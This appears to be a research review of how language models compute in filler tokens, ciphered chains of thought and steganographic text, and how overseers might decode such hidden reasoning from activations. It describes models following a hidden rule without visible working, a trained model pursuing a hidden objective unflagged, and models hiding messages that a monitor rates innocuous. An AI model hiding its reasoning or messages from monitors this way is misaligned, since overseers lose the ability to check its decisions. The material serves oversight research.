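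The variable-counting task provides better evidence. Animal names used as filler helped Qwen3-235B much more than Fibonacci numbers did. At layer 75, a probe on the animal-name tokens predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 54.7 per cent for Fibonacci numbers, 56 per cent without filler and 20 per cent for guessing. Copying activations from the animal-name run into the Fibonacci run recovered over 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy at layers up to 30, and none at layer 70 or later. But copying at the first layer is close to swapping the tokens, so the early recovery is little evidence of where the counting happens.

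Attempts to train Qwen3-235B to compute over filler tokens failed. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, the model scored 73.6 per cent with filler and 73.2 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. Training it to imitate Opus 4.5's filler didn't help either, because the tokens don't contain whatever Opus 4.5 computes over them.

A model that benefits from filler can sometimes produce its own. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words, and after seeing a few examples, it produced filler in 71 per cent of attempts. With 25 counting tokens, it solved 45.8 per cent of systems of equations on those attempts, compared with 28.7 per cent without filler.

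### A hidden rule beside the visible task

In all these experiments, the model used filler tokens to do better on the task it was openly given. An overseer may worry more about a model that uses those tokens to work on something else.

Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 four-digit multiplication problems, with an instruction in the system prompt to answer "N/A" whenever the product met a certain condition. In the easiest version, the condition was that the product was odd. In the next, it was that the product left a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and in the hardest, that four times the product left a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The model had to check a property of a number it had not written down.

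Without filler, Opus 4.5 correctly answered "N/A" for 33.5 per cent of the odd products. With counting from 1 to 100, it did so for 44.5 per cent, and its accuracy on the problems it did answer was the same as without the extra rule. The two harder conditions showed no significant gain, and the middle one went from 8.7 to 10 per cent. Qwen3-235B went from zero to 98.8 per cent on the odd products, but following the hidden rule visibly lowered its accuracy on the other problems, from 69.4 to 52.1 per cent.

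The 11-point gain for Opus 4.5 is no larger than its gain on ordinary arithmetic, but it matters more for oversight. If filler helps a model multiply, a monitor that misses the working can still identify the task and check the product. In this experiment, the model also computed whether to do the task at all, and it wrote the same count from 1 to 100 either way. A monitor without the system prompt would see an unexplained "N/A" and no working from which to infer the rule. A drop in multiplication accuracy would not reveal the rule either.

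The rule is very easy, though. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model only had to check two final digits, and it still missed more than half of the cases. The researchers had also given it the rule openly, and they do not claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in realistic misconduct. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) goes further and reports that a Qwen3.5-9B model trained for the purpose pursued a hidden multi-step objective that a strong text monitor did not flag.

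### How much reasoning fits

Filler is a poor substitute for written reasoning. It raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions from 17 to 31 per cent. That gain is less than a fifth of the gap to the 96.8 per cent that Opus 4.5 reached with its reasoning written out. The tasks on which filler helped involve recalling two or three facts, doing a handful of arithmetic operations, or checking whether a number is odd. Planning a long sabotage would require far more, but deciding whether a condition holds before doing something harmful might not. The hidden-rule experiment is closer to the second case.

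The accuracy gains also measure only what filler adds. Opus 4.5 solved 45.8 per cent of the arithmetic problems with no filler and no written steps, so most of its hidden computation on that task did not depend on filler. A model may use filler even on problems it would have solved without it, which would not change its accuracy.

Filler may matter less for newer models. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.2 got 23.2 per cent of the arithmetic problems right without filler, and GPT-5.5 got 99.8 per cent. The researchers couldn't fully rule out selection effects for either model, but at face value GPT-5.5 solved nearly every problem without filler, while Opus 4.5 solved little more than half with a hundred numbers to count through. Filler cannot noticeably improve a score as high as GPT-5.5's, so measuring its benefit to such a model would require harder problems.

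## Recovering hidden values from filler positions

Gains in accuracy show that some models benefit from filler tokens, but not what the models compute at those tokens. Brauer and colleagues tried to read the intermediate values of short calculations from the activations of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without training either model to use filler. Using a language model as judge, they recovered the hidden values on 82 to 94 per cent of the questions that the models answered correctly. They trained no probe and didn't show the judge the questions.

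### Four tasks with known hidden values

To score a decoder, the researchers needed questions for which they knew the intermediate results a model had to compute.

| Task | Example | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The atomic number of silicon plus 62 | 14 |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of boron plus the atomic number of neptunium | 5 and 93 |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of France | Paris |
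| System of equations | bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21; what is 2 × cad − 29? | 79 |

The first three tasks require recalling facts. For one-fact addition, the researchers first asked the model about each fact separately and dropped those it didn't reliably recall. For two-fact addition, they used only elements with atomic numbers up to 100. The equations involve no recall and were not in an earlier workshop version of the study. Their variables have nonsense names, and their prompts also define irrelevant variables. Every prompt contains five solved examples, an instruction to answer immediately, and a run of dots, numbers or letters.

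Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations from 31 to 61 per cent. It raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 trained to reason in text, from 31 to 46 per cent on the equations and from 39 to 48 per cent on two-fact addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, and accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled filler than with ordered filler.

The gain was sometimes smaller. DeepSeek V3 answered about 22 per cent of two-fact questions correctly without filler (112 of 500) and about 24 per cent with ten dots (244 of 1,000). Much of the detailed evidence below comes from this task. It can show what the model computes at the dots, but not that the model needed them.

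### From two facts to a sum

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position and recorded the top-ranked number. For DeepSeek V3 on two-fact addition with ten filler dots, the lens was most often right at a different combination of layer and position for each value. The percentages below cover the 244 questions the model answered correctly.

| Value | In the boron example | Best position | Best layer | Lens correct (%) |
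|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 5 | The label "Filler:" just before the dots | 50 | 78.7 |
| Second atomic number | 93 | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8 |
| Sum | 98 | The position where the model answers | 59 | 88.5 |

The sum appears one layer before the model's final output, so reading it there tells an overseer little beyond the answer itself. But the two atomic numbers never appear in the text. Kimi K2 showed the same general arrangement, and so did DeepSeek V3 when the filler was 50 dots or counting. Without filler, the lens still found the sum at the answer position, but it found the atomic numbers less often and no longer in separate places.

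The researchers ran compressed versions of both models, with most weights stored in four bits. When they repeated the DeepSeek V3 analysis on the official eight-bit version, the main change was that the best position for the second atomic number moved four positions later. They also tried the Jacobian lens, which had no advantage over the logit lens on this task. For all three values, the two lenses did best at the same position and layer, and their scores were within two percentage points of each other.

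### Decoding without knowing the values

Checking for 5 and 93 requires knowing those numbers beforehand. Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that produces its own candidates, to find out how much an overseer could learn without knowing the numbers.

They first run the model on a batch of questions and record the residual stream at every layer and filler position. They then apply the logit lens to layers 30 to 60, the upper half of the network, where it is more reliable. At each layer ℓ and position t, the lens gives a probability P for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens related to the prompt's format score highly on every question, so the researchers subtract each token's average probability across the batch and add up what remains:

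score(token) = Σ over ℓ and t of [P(token at ℓ, t) − average P(token at ℓ, t)]

Suppose that at one dot, in one layer, the token "Filler" has a probability of 0.30 against an average of 0.29, while "93" has 0.05 against an average of 0.001. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.01 for "Filler" and 0.049 for "93", so "93" now ranks higher. Adding up the differences over many positions and layers also favours a token that appears weakly many times over one that appears strongly only once.

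When the filler itself consists of numbers, the subtraction removes numbers that are also part of the calculation. The method also requires a batch of comparable runs. The researchers had hundreds of questions in the same format with the same filler, whereas an overseer with a single unusual transcript would have to find or create similar runs.

The output is the 50 tokens with the highest scores. One list that Brauer and colleagues print evidently comes from a question about boron and neptunium. The Chinese character for boron is first (both models often produce Chinese tokens at this stage), and "Neptune" is second. "93" is fourth, "5" is sixth and "Np", the symbol for neptunium, is seventh. "Californ" is eighth, perhaps because element 98 is californium. The list also contains irrelevant tokens such as "filler" and a full stop.

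In the last step, a judge model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the list and guesses the hidden values. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer. Its instructions for the addition tasks state that the tokens come from a model doing a calculation and specify how many numbers to name, but a real overseer might have neither piece of information.

### How much the judge contributes

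The table shows how often each method had the hidden value among its top two candidates. For two-fact addition, the top two candidates had to be the two atomic numbers. In the column without a judge, only number tokens are ranked on the numerical tasks, and either English or Chinese names count on the letter task.

| Task and model | No judge (%) | Haiku (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
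| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 80.6 per cent on two-fact addition without a judge, so training it to reason in text does not seem to have made this computation harder to read.

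A capable judge could score well by guessing what such questions usually involve, so the researchers gave it the token list from a different question of the same type. Its accuracy fell to about 1 per cent, so it had been relying on information specific to the question.

Two further controls on two-fact addition tested what kind of information Sonnet used. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists, its accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3 to 36.4 per cent, about what the ranking achieves without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two atomic numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2 per cent. Sonnet needed both the numbers and the element names. If "boron" is near the top of a list, a judge can use boron's atomic number to pick out the 5 even when other numbers rank above it.

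For Kimi K2, accuracy fell from 90.0 to 73.1 per cent with only numbers, and to 28.2 per cent when the right numbers were replaced. Its lists already ranked the atomic numbers more clearly, so the judge had less to add.

The judge's contribution therefore depends on words that identify the numbers. On the equations, which have only nonsense names, neither judge improved on the ranking by more than half a percentage point. An overseer could expect a judge to help when a model reasons about people, places or substances, but probably not when it manipulates bare quantities.

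When the ranking missed a value, it usually included another number from the same calculation. On DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions, at least one atomic number was missing from the top two in 946 of 1,460 cases. In 98.4 per cent of those, the list contained the sum or a number within 1 of an atomic number, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance. On one-fact addition, the most common wrong candidate was the number given in the prompt.

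The equations show how much of a longer calculation such a list can contain. In the example from the first table, the model starts with 50, doubles it to 100, subtracts 21 to get 79, doubles that to 158, and subtracts 29 to reach 129. Across 1,824 questions of this form that the model answered correctly, each step was among the top five numbers at the following rates.

| Step | In the example | Among the top five numbers (%) |
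|---|---|---|
| Starting value, given in the prompt | 50 | 21.9 |
| First product | 100 | 41.8 |
| Middle variable | 79 | 94.8 |
| Second product | 158 | 85.6 |
| Answer | 129 | 65.0 |

The headline figure of 82 per cent for this task refers to the middle variable, which is the easiest step to recover; the first product is much harder. The list of values also omits the order of the steps and the operations between them. An overseer who sees 79, 158 and 129 might guess that the model doubled the first number, but would have to work out the rest.

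### Testing whether the model uses the values

Finding 93 at a dot doesn't establish that the answer depends on that value. At each layer and position, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which later positions read through attention. Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values at the filler positions of one question, the target, with those from another question, the donor. They left the target's question and visible filler unchanged.

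Transplanting the entire filler region moved the donor's answer from 96th to 11th place among the target's possible next tokens, but the target gave that answer in only 13 per cent of cases. The filler positions evidently hold information that influences the answer, but they don't determine it alone. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend directly to the target's question, which the transplant doesn't change.

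The researchers also tested more precisely whether the positions where the lens finds a value are the ones that matter for the answer. They gave DeepSeek V3 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions when counted with the surrounding tokens. They paired questions that shared one element, such as boron plus neptunium and carbon plus neptunium, so only the other atomic number differed. At 12 of the 53 positions, the lens ranked the first atomic number highest in more than 15 per cent of questions in at least one layer.

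| Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Answer swapped outright (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4 |
| The 12 where the lens finds the first number | 65 | 4.4 |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0.0 |

The 12 positions account for 93 per cent of the effect of transplanting all 53. For the second atomic number, 16 positions account for 85 per cent. This is good evidence that the lens detects values the model uses, since a coincidental reading would not predict which positions change the answer. Outright swaps were rare, so the test doesn't show that an overseer could reliably control the answer by editing what the lens displays.

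The transplants also address a doubt raised by Baherwani and colleagues, who found in one experiment that filler helped even when it couldn't attend to the question. Such filler could have no content specific to the question, so transplanting it would make no difference. Transplanting filler did make a difference on the tasks that Brauer and colleagues tested, so at least part of the model's computation there involves the question.

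Both groups found the useful information spread over several tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied activations between runs with animal names and runs with Fibonacci numbers, copying a single position did not carry over the benefit. Token order also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names and then fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain from animal names, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Their probe, which predicted the final answer, could help detect computation in filler, but an overseer learns more from the atomic numbers because the model never prints them.

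### Readings from wrong answers

The researchers calculated the recovery rates above only from questions that the model answered correctly, because a correct answer makes it reasonable to assume that the model reached the expected intermediate value. With ten dots, this excludes 756 of the 1,000 two-fact questions for DeepSeek V3, so it could make the method look much better than it is.

On those 756 questions, the decoder's top two numbers were the two atomic numbers in 55.4 per cent of cases, compared with 34.0 per cent for correct answers. The sum was in the top two in only 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 21.7 per cent for correct answers. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. The models had usually recalled both facts but failed to add them. The atomic numbers were easier to read partly because the missing sum left more room at the top of the list. With Sonnet as judge, recovery for DeepSeek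 V3 was about the same on wrong and correct answers, at 83.6 and 82.4 per cent.

This fits the idea that models often recall a fact too late in the network to use it. The readings don't measure that timing, though, and a model that is bad at adding without written steps could produce the same pattern.

Questions about capital cities failed differently. The city's name was among DeepSeek V3's top two candidates in 58.3 per cent of correct answers and 47.9 per cent of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the rates were 57.5 and 41.6 per cent. In some of the wrong answers, the model seems not to have recalled the city. An overseer could use this difference to tell a missing fact from a failed calculation, which it could not do from the wrong answer alone.

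### What the procedure could miss

In all four tasks, a token or a short name can express the hidden value. No single token expresses a goal or an intention to deceive, but Brauer and colleagues suggest that a capable judge might infer either from related words in the list. They are less hopeful about quantities such as a probability distribution over several options, and about concepts whose vocabulary never appears in the lens.

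The procedure would also miss information held in directions that the output matrix ignores, or in the pattern of attention between positions. Agreement between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens is not evidence that such information is absent, because both convert activations into vocabulary tokens. The researchers leave open whether trained probes or decoders that answer in sentences could find more.

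Neither model had an incentive to hide anything, and the researchers don't claim that the procedure would work against a model trained to disguise its computation. They also measured content recovery on questions known to require a calculation. An overseer would first need to know whether there was anything to recover, and how often the procedure returns plausible values when the model has computed nothing of interest. The shuffled lists show that the judge can't guess the right values without evidence, but they don't measure this false-alarm rate.

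The procedure also requires access to every layer's activations, so outside researchers can apply it to open-weight models but not to Claude, Gemini or GPT. Only their developers could run it on those models.

### A small model trained with filler

Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had earlier looked for hidden steps in a far smaller model, the same size as the one Pfau and colleagues trained. The task was a variant of their search for three items that sum to zero. Each item was a group of three digits, and the digits in each position had to sum to zero modulo 10. The training data mixed examples with written steps and examples with filler in place of those steps.

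In the first two layers, the logit lens showed mainly numbers from the problem and its intermediate steps. Filler tokens began to rank first in the third layer and dominated the fourth, where a number often ranked second. Bharadwaj concluded that the model calculates early and then overwrites the results with filler. To recover the steps, he changed the decoding to pick the highest-ranked token that wasn't filler whenever filler came first.

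An accompanying post, *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, reports that this method gave a "100% match" between the model's true-or-false answers with the filler and its answers with the substituted tokens. This shows that the substitution didn't harm performance, but not that the recovered steps were right.

The method's output is also hard to interpret because the system feeds each substituted token back to the model as input for the next step. After the first few substitutions, the model is continuing a sequence of written steps, as it was trained to do. It may be solving the problem afresh in text instead of revealing what it would have computed at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving the filler in place and reading the activations there.

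It is also unclear how much the small model relied on its filler. In the written examples, later steps depended on earlier results, and Pfau and colleagues had found that a model trained on such examples usually gained nothing from filler. Bharadwaj reports no accuracy figure without filler that would settle this, and he did not transplant activations to test whether the second-ranked numbers affected the answer.

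A reader of the post objected that replacing each written token with a dot gives the model little reason to change its internal computation, so the steps should be easy to read. If so, the result is weak evidence about a model under pressure to hide its reasoning. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were under no such pressure either, but Brauer and colleagues had not trained them on matching written steps, so that kind of training cannot explain why their intermediate values were readable.

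## Reading reasoning written in a cipher

Filler tokens leave nothing in the text to decode, but anyone with the key can read reasoning written in a cipher, so an overseer can work from the text, the activations or both. Fang and Marks tried using the activations of a model they had trained to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. For example, "capital" becomes "pncvgny" and "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". Digits and punctuation stay the same.

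### Training a model to reason in ROT-13

Prompting alone did not get Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 or two Qwen3 models to reason legibly in ROT-13, even about the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku managed it, but it is not an open-weight model.

Fang and Marks therefore fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. They collected its normal responses to a large set of prompts from real chatbot conversations, converted the reasoning in each response to ROT-13, and left the final reply in English. They then trained the model on 85,500 of these examples, using each one twice. The training method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each of the chosen weight matrices. Fang and Marks used rank 8, so each correction can act along only eight independent directions, in a model whose residual stream has 8,192.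 They left the output matrix unchanged, so the logit lens decoded activations with the same matrix that the original model used for English.

The model correctly answered 72 per cent of 50 questions of the same kind. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, it has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. Its enciphered reasoning named the right person in 73.5 per cent of cases and the right state in 83.7 per cent, allowing for small spelling mistakes, which were common. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 45 of the questions, and the answer key contains errors, so the 72 per cent is approximate. For example, the key gives Elizabeth Blackwell's birthplace as New York instead of England, and Ken Kesey's as Oregon instead of Colorado. The decoding results don't depend on the key, because each readout is compared with what the model wrote,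 right or wrong.

### The English word beneath the cipher

Tokenisers are built for ordinary text, so they break a word like "pncvgny" into several fragments. At each fragment, Fang and Marks applied the logit lens and checked whether its top token was the English translation of the word the model was writing. They repeated this at every layer and averaged the results over the reasoning on all 50 questions.

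The match was best around layer 58 of 80. At layer 40, the lens returned mostly nonsense, with some recognisable words. The last layers have to produce the next fragment of cipher, which would explain why the best readings come from somewhat earlier layers.

The table follows one sentence from the model's reasoning about Theodore Roosevelt's birthplace. The third row keeps only tokens that the lens scored highly.

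| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The model's output | Gur pncvgny bs Arj Lbex vf Nyonal, abg Arj Lbex Pvgl. |
| Lens at layer 40 | capital ization enheim … indeed tes rather … New ark |
| Lens at layer 58, confident tokens only | capital New indeed Albany longer York City itself |
| The same sentence in English | The capital of New York is Albany, not New York City. |

A reader could guess the sentence from the third row, but the word "not" is missing. The year 1905, which the cipher leaves in plain digits, came out as "190" because the tokeniser splits it in two and the second part fell below the threshold. Dropped negations and digits are minor in a question about state capitals, but they would matter more to a monitor trying to tell whether a model had decided for or against doing something.

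The lens also returns words associated with the topic but absent from the reasoning. Around Roosevelt's name it gave "TR" and "Rough", presumably from the Rough Riders, the cavalry regiment he served in. One version gave "Manhattan", his birthplace, although the model had written only "New York City". Without the key, an overseer could not tell these associations from what the model wrote.

### Reconstructing whole transcripts

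To turn the readings into prose, Fang and Marks built a pipeline that uses no knowledge of the cipher:

1. Run the model on a question and record its activations.
2. Apply the logit lens at each token and drop repeated words, since several fragments of one cipher word often give the same translation.
3. Tell a small model, Llama 8B, that the result is a corrupted transcript and ask it to reconstruct the original paragraph.
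4. Give a larger model, Llama 70B, the reconstruction and the true reasoning in English, and ask it to rate their similarity from 0 to 10.

Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the lens over layers 54 to 62 barely improved on layer 58 alone. Keeping only the lens's confident tokens improved the score significantly, evidently because fewer words gave the small model less noise to build into the story.

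Fang and Marks compared these scores with two baselines, the grader's score for the raw cipher text and its score for transcripts from two different questions picked at random. The second is harder to beat because all 50 questions ask for the capital of a state connected with a famous person. Any two transcripts therefore share a lot of wording about finding the person, then the state, then the capital. A reconstruction can earn some points without recovering anything specific to its question, so only the margin above this baseline measures decoding.

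The small model also adds claims that appear nowhere in the reasoning. For the question about Sally Ride, it wrote that she was born in 1951, which is true, and in Sacramento, which is false. Another question asked about the US secretary of state in 2009. The enciphered reasoning names Hillary Clinton and never mentions her predecessor, Condoleezza Rice, but the lens returned the fragment "Cond" several times before it reached Clinton's name. The small model expanded this fragment into a statement that Rice held the office under George W. Bush, then discussed Clinton's birthplace without explaining the switch.

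"Cond" may have appeared because the model represented Rice, who was in office until January 2009, as a candidate before settling on Clinton. If so, the lens picked up something that a perfect translation of the text would have missed, and the grader would have marked the reconstruction down for it because it compares the reconstruction only with the text. But the experiment does not distinguish a rejected candidate from a stray association.

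In the printed examples, each lens transcript continues past the end of the reasoning, with words that look like a readout of the model's final reply. That reply is in plain English and repeats the person and the answer. If the small model received this part too, some of what it recovered had never been enciphered, which could have raised the scores. This can't explain the whole result, because the readings from the middle of the transcripts are too good.

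### Concept vectors from plain English

In an appendix, Fang and Marks test concept vectors that they built from plain English for each person and state. Each vector's similarity to the model's activations peaked near where the enciphered text discussed that person or state. The difference from a random control was greatest around layer 20 and shrank slowly in later layers.

The vectors came from English text and also worked on cipher text, so the model must represent "Sally Ride" and "Fnyyl Evqr" in similar ways. They also work best much earlier in the network than the logit lens does. This would make sense if the early layers turn the cipher back into familiar concepts, the middle layers process those concepts much as the original model did, and the late layers choose the next English word and encipher it. Fang and Marks did not causally test this explanation.

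The experiment also measures an average tendency, so it doesn't show what share of mentions a monitor would catch at a fixed threshold, or how often the monitor would raise a false alarm over a different astronaut.

Fang and Marks compare their findings with earlier work on multilingual models, which reported that the middle layers represent text from many languages in a form based on the dominant language. On this view, the model treats a cipher like another foreign language. The dominant language need not be English. Chinese words appear among the ROT-13 readings, as they did when Brauer and colleagues read DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 over filler tokens, so an overseer who searched only for English words would miss some of the content.

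### An easy cipher and a light change

An overseer could read this model's reasoning without using activations, because a few lines of code undo ROT-13, and someone who didn't recognise the cipher could try all 25 possible shifts. Such a weak cipher is useful in an experiment because it gives the researchers an exact translation to score against. However, the study tests whether the method works without showing a case in which an overseer would have to rely on it.

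A less convenient cipher replaces each letter with an arbitrary substitute, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Specialised programs can still break it by counting letter frequencies if they have enough text. Language models, which are the likely text monitors, do worse. *Rashid* (2026) reports a test on 150 passages enciphered this way, in five languages including Hindi and Polish. Models that didn't know the key or the original language were far from deciphering the passages, even when explicitly told to, though the researchers allow that training or better prompts might help. Reasoning in English would also be easier to decipher than these multilingual passages.

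The way Fang and Marks trained their model is a more serious limitation. Every training example was the original model's own English reasoning, converted letter by letter. The smallest change that fits such data is for the model to reason as before and add a translation step at each end, and a low-rank correction favours small changes. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their method may have preserved much of the original model's activation space. They expect that a code emerging from reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not map neatly onto English, and that the activations could also be less aligned with English.

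Two studies of models with planted behaviours support this caution, although neither involves ciphers. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. The logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles still detected habits much more easily after some training methods than others. Mixing a habit into one of the model's original training stages often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Habits were generally far harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's responses. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two public collections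 of such models and found that what the logit lens recovered varied with how capable each model remained after training. A successful reading of one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about a model that acquired the same behaviour differently.

### Harder codes

*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a character-level model designed to work out what each symbol means from context alone. The researchers gave it passages in which the lower-case letters had been scrambled by a random substitution, then used a probe on the model to recover the key. The probe's accuracy rose as the model read further and was nearly perfect by the end of the passage. A model can therefore contain the information needed to break a cipher without being given the key. But this model was built to treat every symbol as arbitrary, and it was reading someone else's text rather than reasoning in its own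 code.

Codes that replace whole words are harder to read with the logit lens. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) swapped words in the examples they gave to language models, so that "school" might become "apple" throughout. As a control, they replaced each occurrence with a different random word, which left no code to learn. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged the sentiment of product reviews correctly 72.3 per cent of the time under the consistent code and 64.7 per cent under the random one, so it had learned something about the substitutions.

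The researchers then applied the logit lens just before each substituted word and compared the ranks of the original word and its substitute. At first the original ranked higher, but as the model saw more examples of the consistent code, the substitute overtook it in the deeper layers. The random condition showed no trend. They call the evidence promising but weak. Other methods they tried, including patchscopes, did not work.

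For an overseer, this is close to the opposite of the ROT-13 result, where the lens turned cipher into English. Here it increasingly favoured the code word. That shows the model had learned which word to expect, but seeing "apple" in the readout doesn't help an overseer work out that it means "school". Earlier layers or concept vectors might still reveal the original meaning, but the experiment didn't test this. It also used text in the prompt, not the model's own reasoning.

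### Codes that come from reinforcement learning

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in a private vocabulary of new tokens. The tokens started with random vectors, so none was based on an English word. In the first phase of training, the new tokens could draw on a written English chain of thought, but the answer could draw only on the question and the new tokens, so the activations at those tokens had to carry whatever the answer needed from the English. The model then learned to produce the tokens from the question alone, and reinforcement learning rewarded sequences that led to good responses. The resulting models used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than models reasoning in English and did about as well on mathematics and multi-step questions.

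Such a model would be a much better test of the logit lens than ROT-13. The first phase ties the activations to English reasoning, so the lens might find related words in them. Reinforcement learning does not reward the model for keeping that tie, and researchers could compare the lens's readings before and after this training to see whether they degrade. Scoring the readings would be harder, because a single token might stand for half a step of algebra or for something that has no name.

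Ordinary reasoning models may already drift towards illegible text without anyone designing a code. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Part of this may come from how a provider runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment through a different provider, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original. Training can also make reasoning illegible. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, small models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics reached high accuracy while writing nonsensical tokens, especially when the training sampled their output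 with more randomness.

These strange passages might be a code or meaningless leftovers that training never removed because they did no harm. Fang and Marks's pipeline cannot distinguish the two, since the lens returns a top token at every position and the small model turns whatever it receives into a paragraph. Running the pipeline on meaningless text would show how convincing its output is when there is nothing to decode.

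## Reasoning and messages hidden in innocuous text

Steganography hides the fact that a message exists, whereas a reader who sees a cipher knows there is something to decode. Current models can already hide short messages in innocent-looking text, but most cannot yet use such text as working memory for a hidden calculation. This difference affects what an overseer should expect to find in the activations.

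### Recording values and computing them

Schulz and colleagues directly compared models' abilities in hidden messaging and encoded reasoning. A model had to answer an ordinary request while working through a hidden calculation, and record each intermediate value in inconspicuous features of its answer. It gave the result on the last line, which the researchers removed before a monitor read the text. To test messaging, they put the intermediate values in the prompt, so the model only had to record them. To test encoded reasoning, they dropped the ordinary request and had the model write the values as a bare list of code words. They switched off the chain of thought and used the visible answer instead, because models have limited control over their chain of thought and a failure there might not have shown that the task itself was too hard.

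The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each text from 1 to 10 for whether it contained anything unrelated to the request, and the researchers counted a text as covert if it scored 3 or less. At least 94 per cent of ordinary answers met this standard, compared with at most 15 per cent of answers with clumsy insertions. The monitor didn't know the encoding schemes, and could have decoded many of the texts if given a description of the scheme. "Covert" therefore means only that a capable reader with no particular suspicion sees nothing odd.

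Eight frontier models received a description of a scheme and two worked examples. Several could hide a message well. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, recorded 87 per cent of the values correctly in text that the monitor rated 1.2 on average. When the models had to compute the values themselves, essentially none was both accurate and covert.

Accuracy at each position in the sequence suggests why. In messaging, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent from the first value to the tenth. In steganographic reasoning, the models got the first few values right and did no better than guessing on the rest. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the models compute the first steps internally and then write them down, which amounts to messaging.

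If that explanation is right, the hidden notes should not help a model reach the final answer. On the shell game with ten moves, no model did better with hidden notes than when it answered immediately, and only GPT-5.5 benefited from writing code words without a cover text.

The result was different for one cover task, a packing puzzle whose solution is a long list of arbitrary guesses, which can carry information without making the text less sensible. The hidden task was to track a switch through 24 instructions, each of which either flipped it or left it alone. GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 states correctly, and its final answer was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it answered immediately. Chance is 50 per cent, so the model evidently couldn't do this calculation internally and relied on the text. The other eight models' accuracy fell to chance, in most cases within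 the first few steps.

Schulz and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from how much a model has to do in one forward pass. In the packing puzzle, keeping the text coherent takes almost no work, because any guess will do. They did not design their experiments to test this, but if they are right, the danger would be greatest in text full of unimportant choices, such as transcripts of AI agents at work.

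### What training adds

With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Both reached near-perfect accuracy on sequences of five values. After 760 steps, steganographic reasoning had reached only 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model got the first value right every time but was close to chance from the third onward. Letting it invent its own scheme didn't help.

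On the packing puzzle, the same model reached 100 per cent in about twenty steps. In that run, the researchers rewarded every correctly recorded value, which real training would not do because nobody would be grading the hidden notes. They therefore repeated the experiment, rewarding only the final answer. The 35-billion-parameter model learned nothing in 40 steps. The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was answering perfectly by step 30, and its hidden notes also became accurate, although they were not rewarded directly. The prompt had described the scheme, so the model did not invent the idea of hidden notes. Its text was also rated more suspicious, averaging 5.2 against 1.2 at the end of the earlier run.

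In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates finished examples, so it doesn't have to discover the behaviour by trial and error. The table shows how many training steps six models needed to record 95 per cent of a hidden calculation's values correctly in answers to short mathematical questions. The two hidden calculations were a running total modulo 3 and the shell game. With encoded reasoning, no model needed more than 200 steps to reach that level.

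| Model | Total: messaging | Total: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
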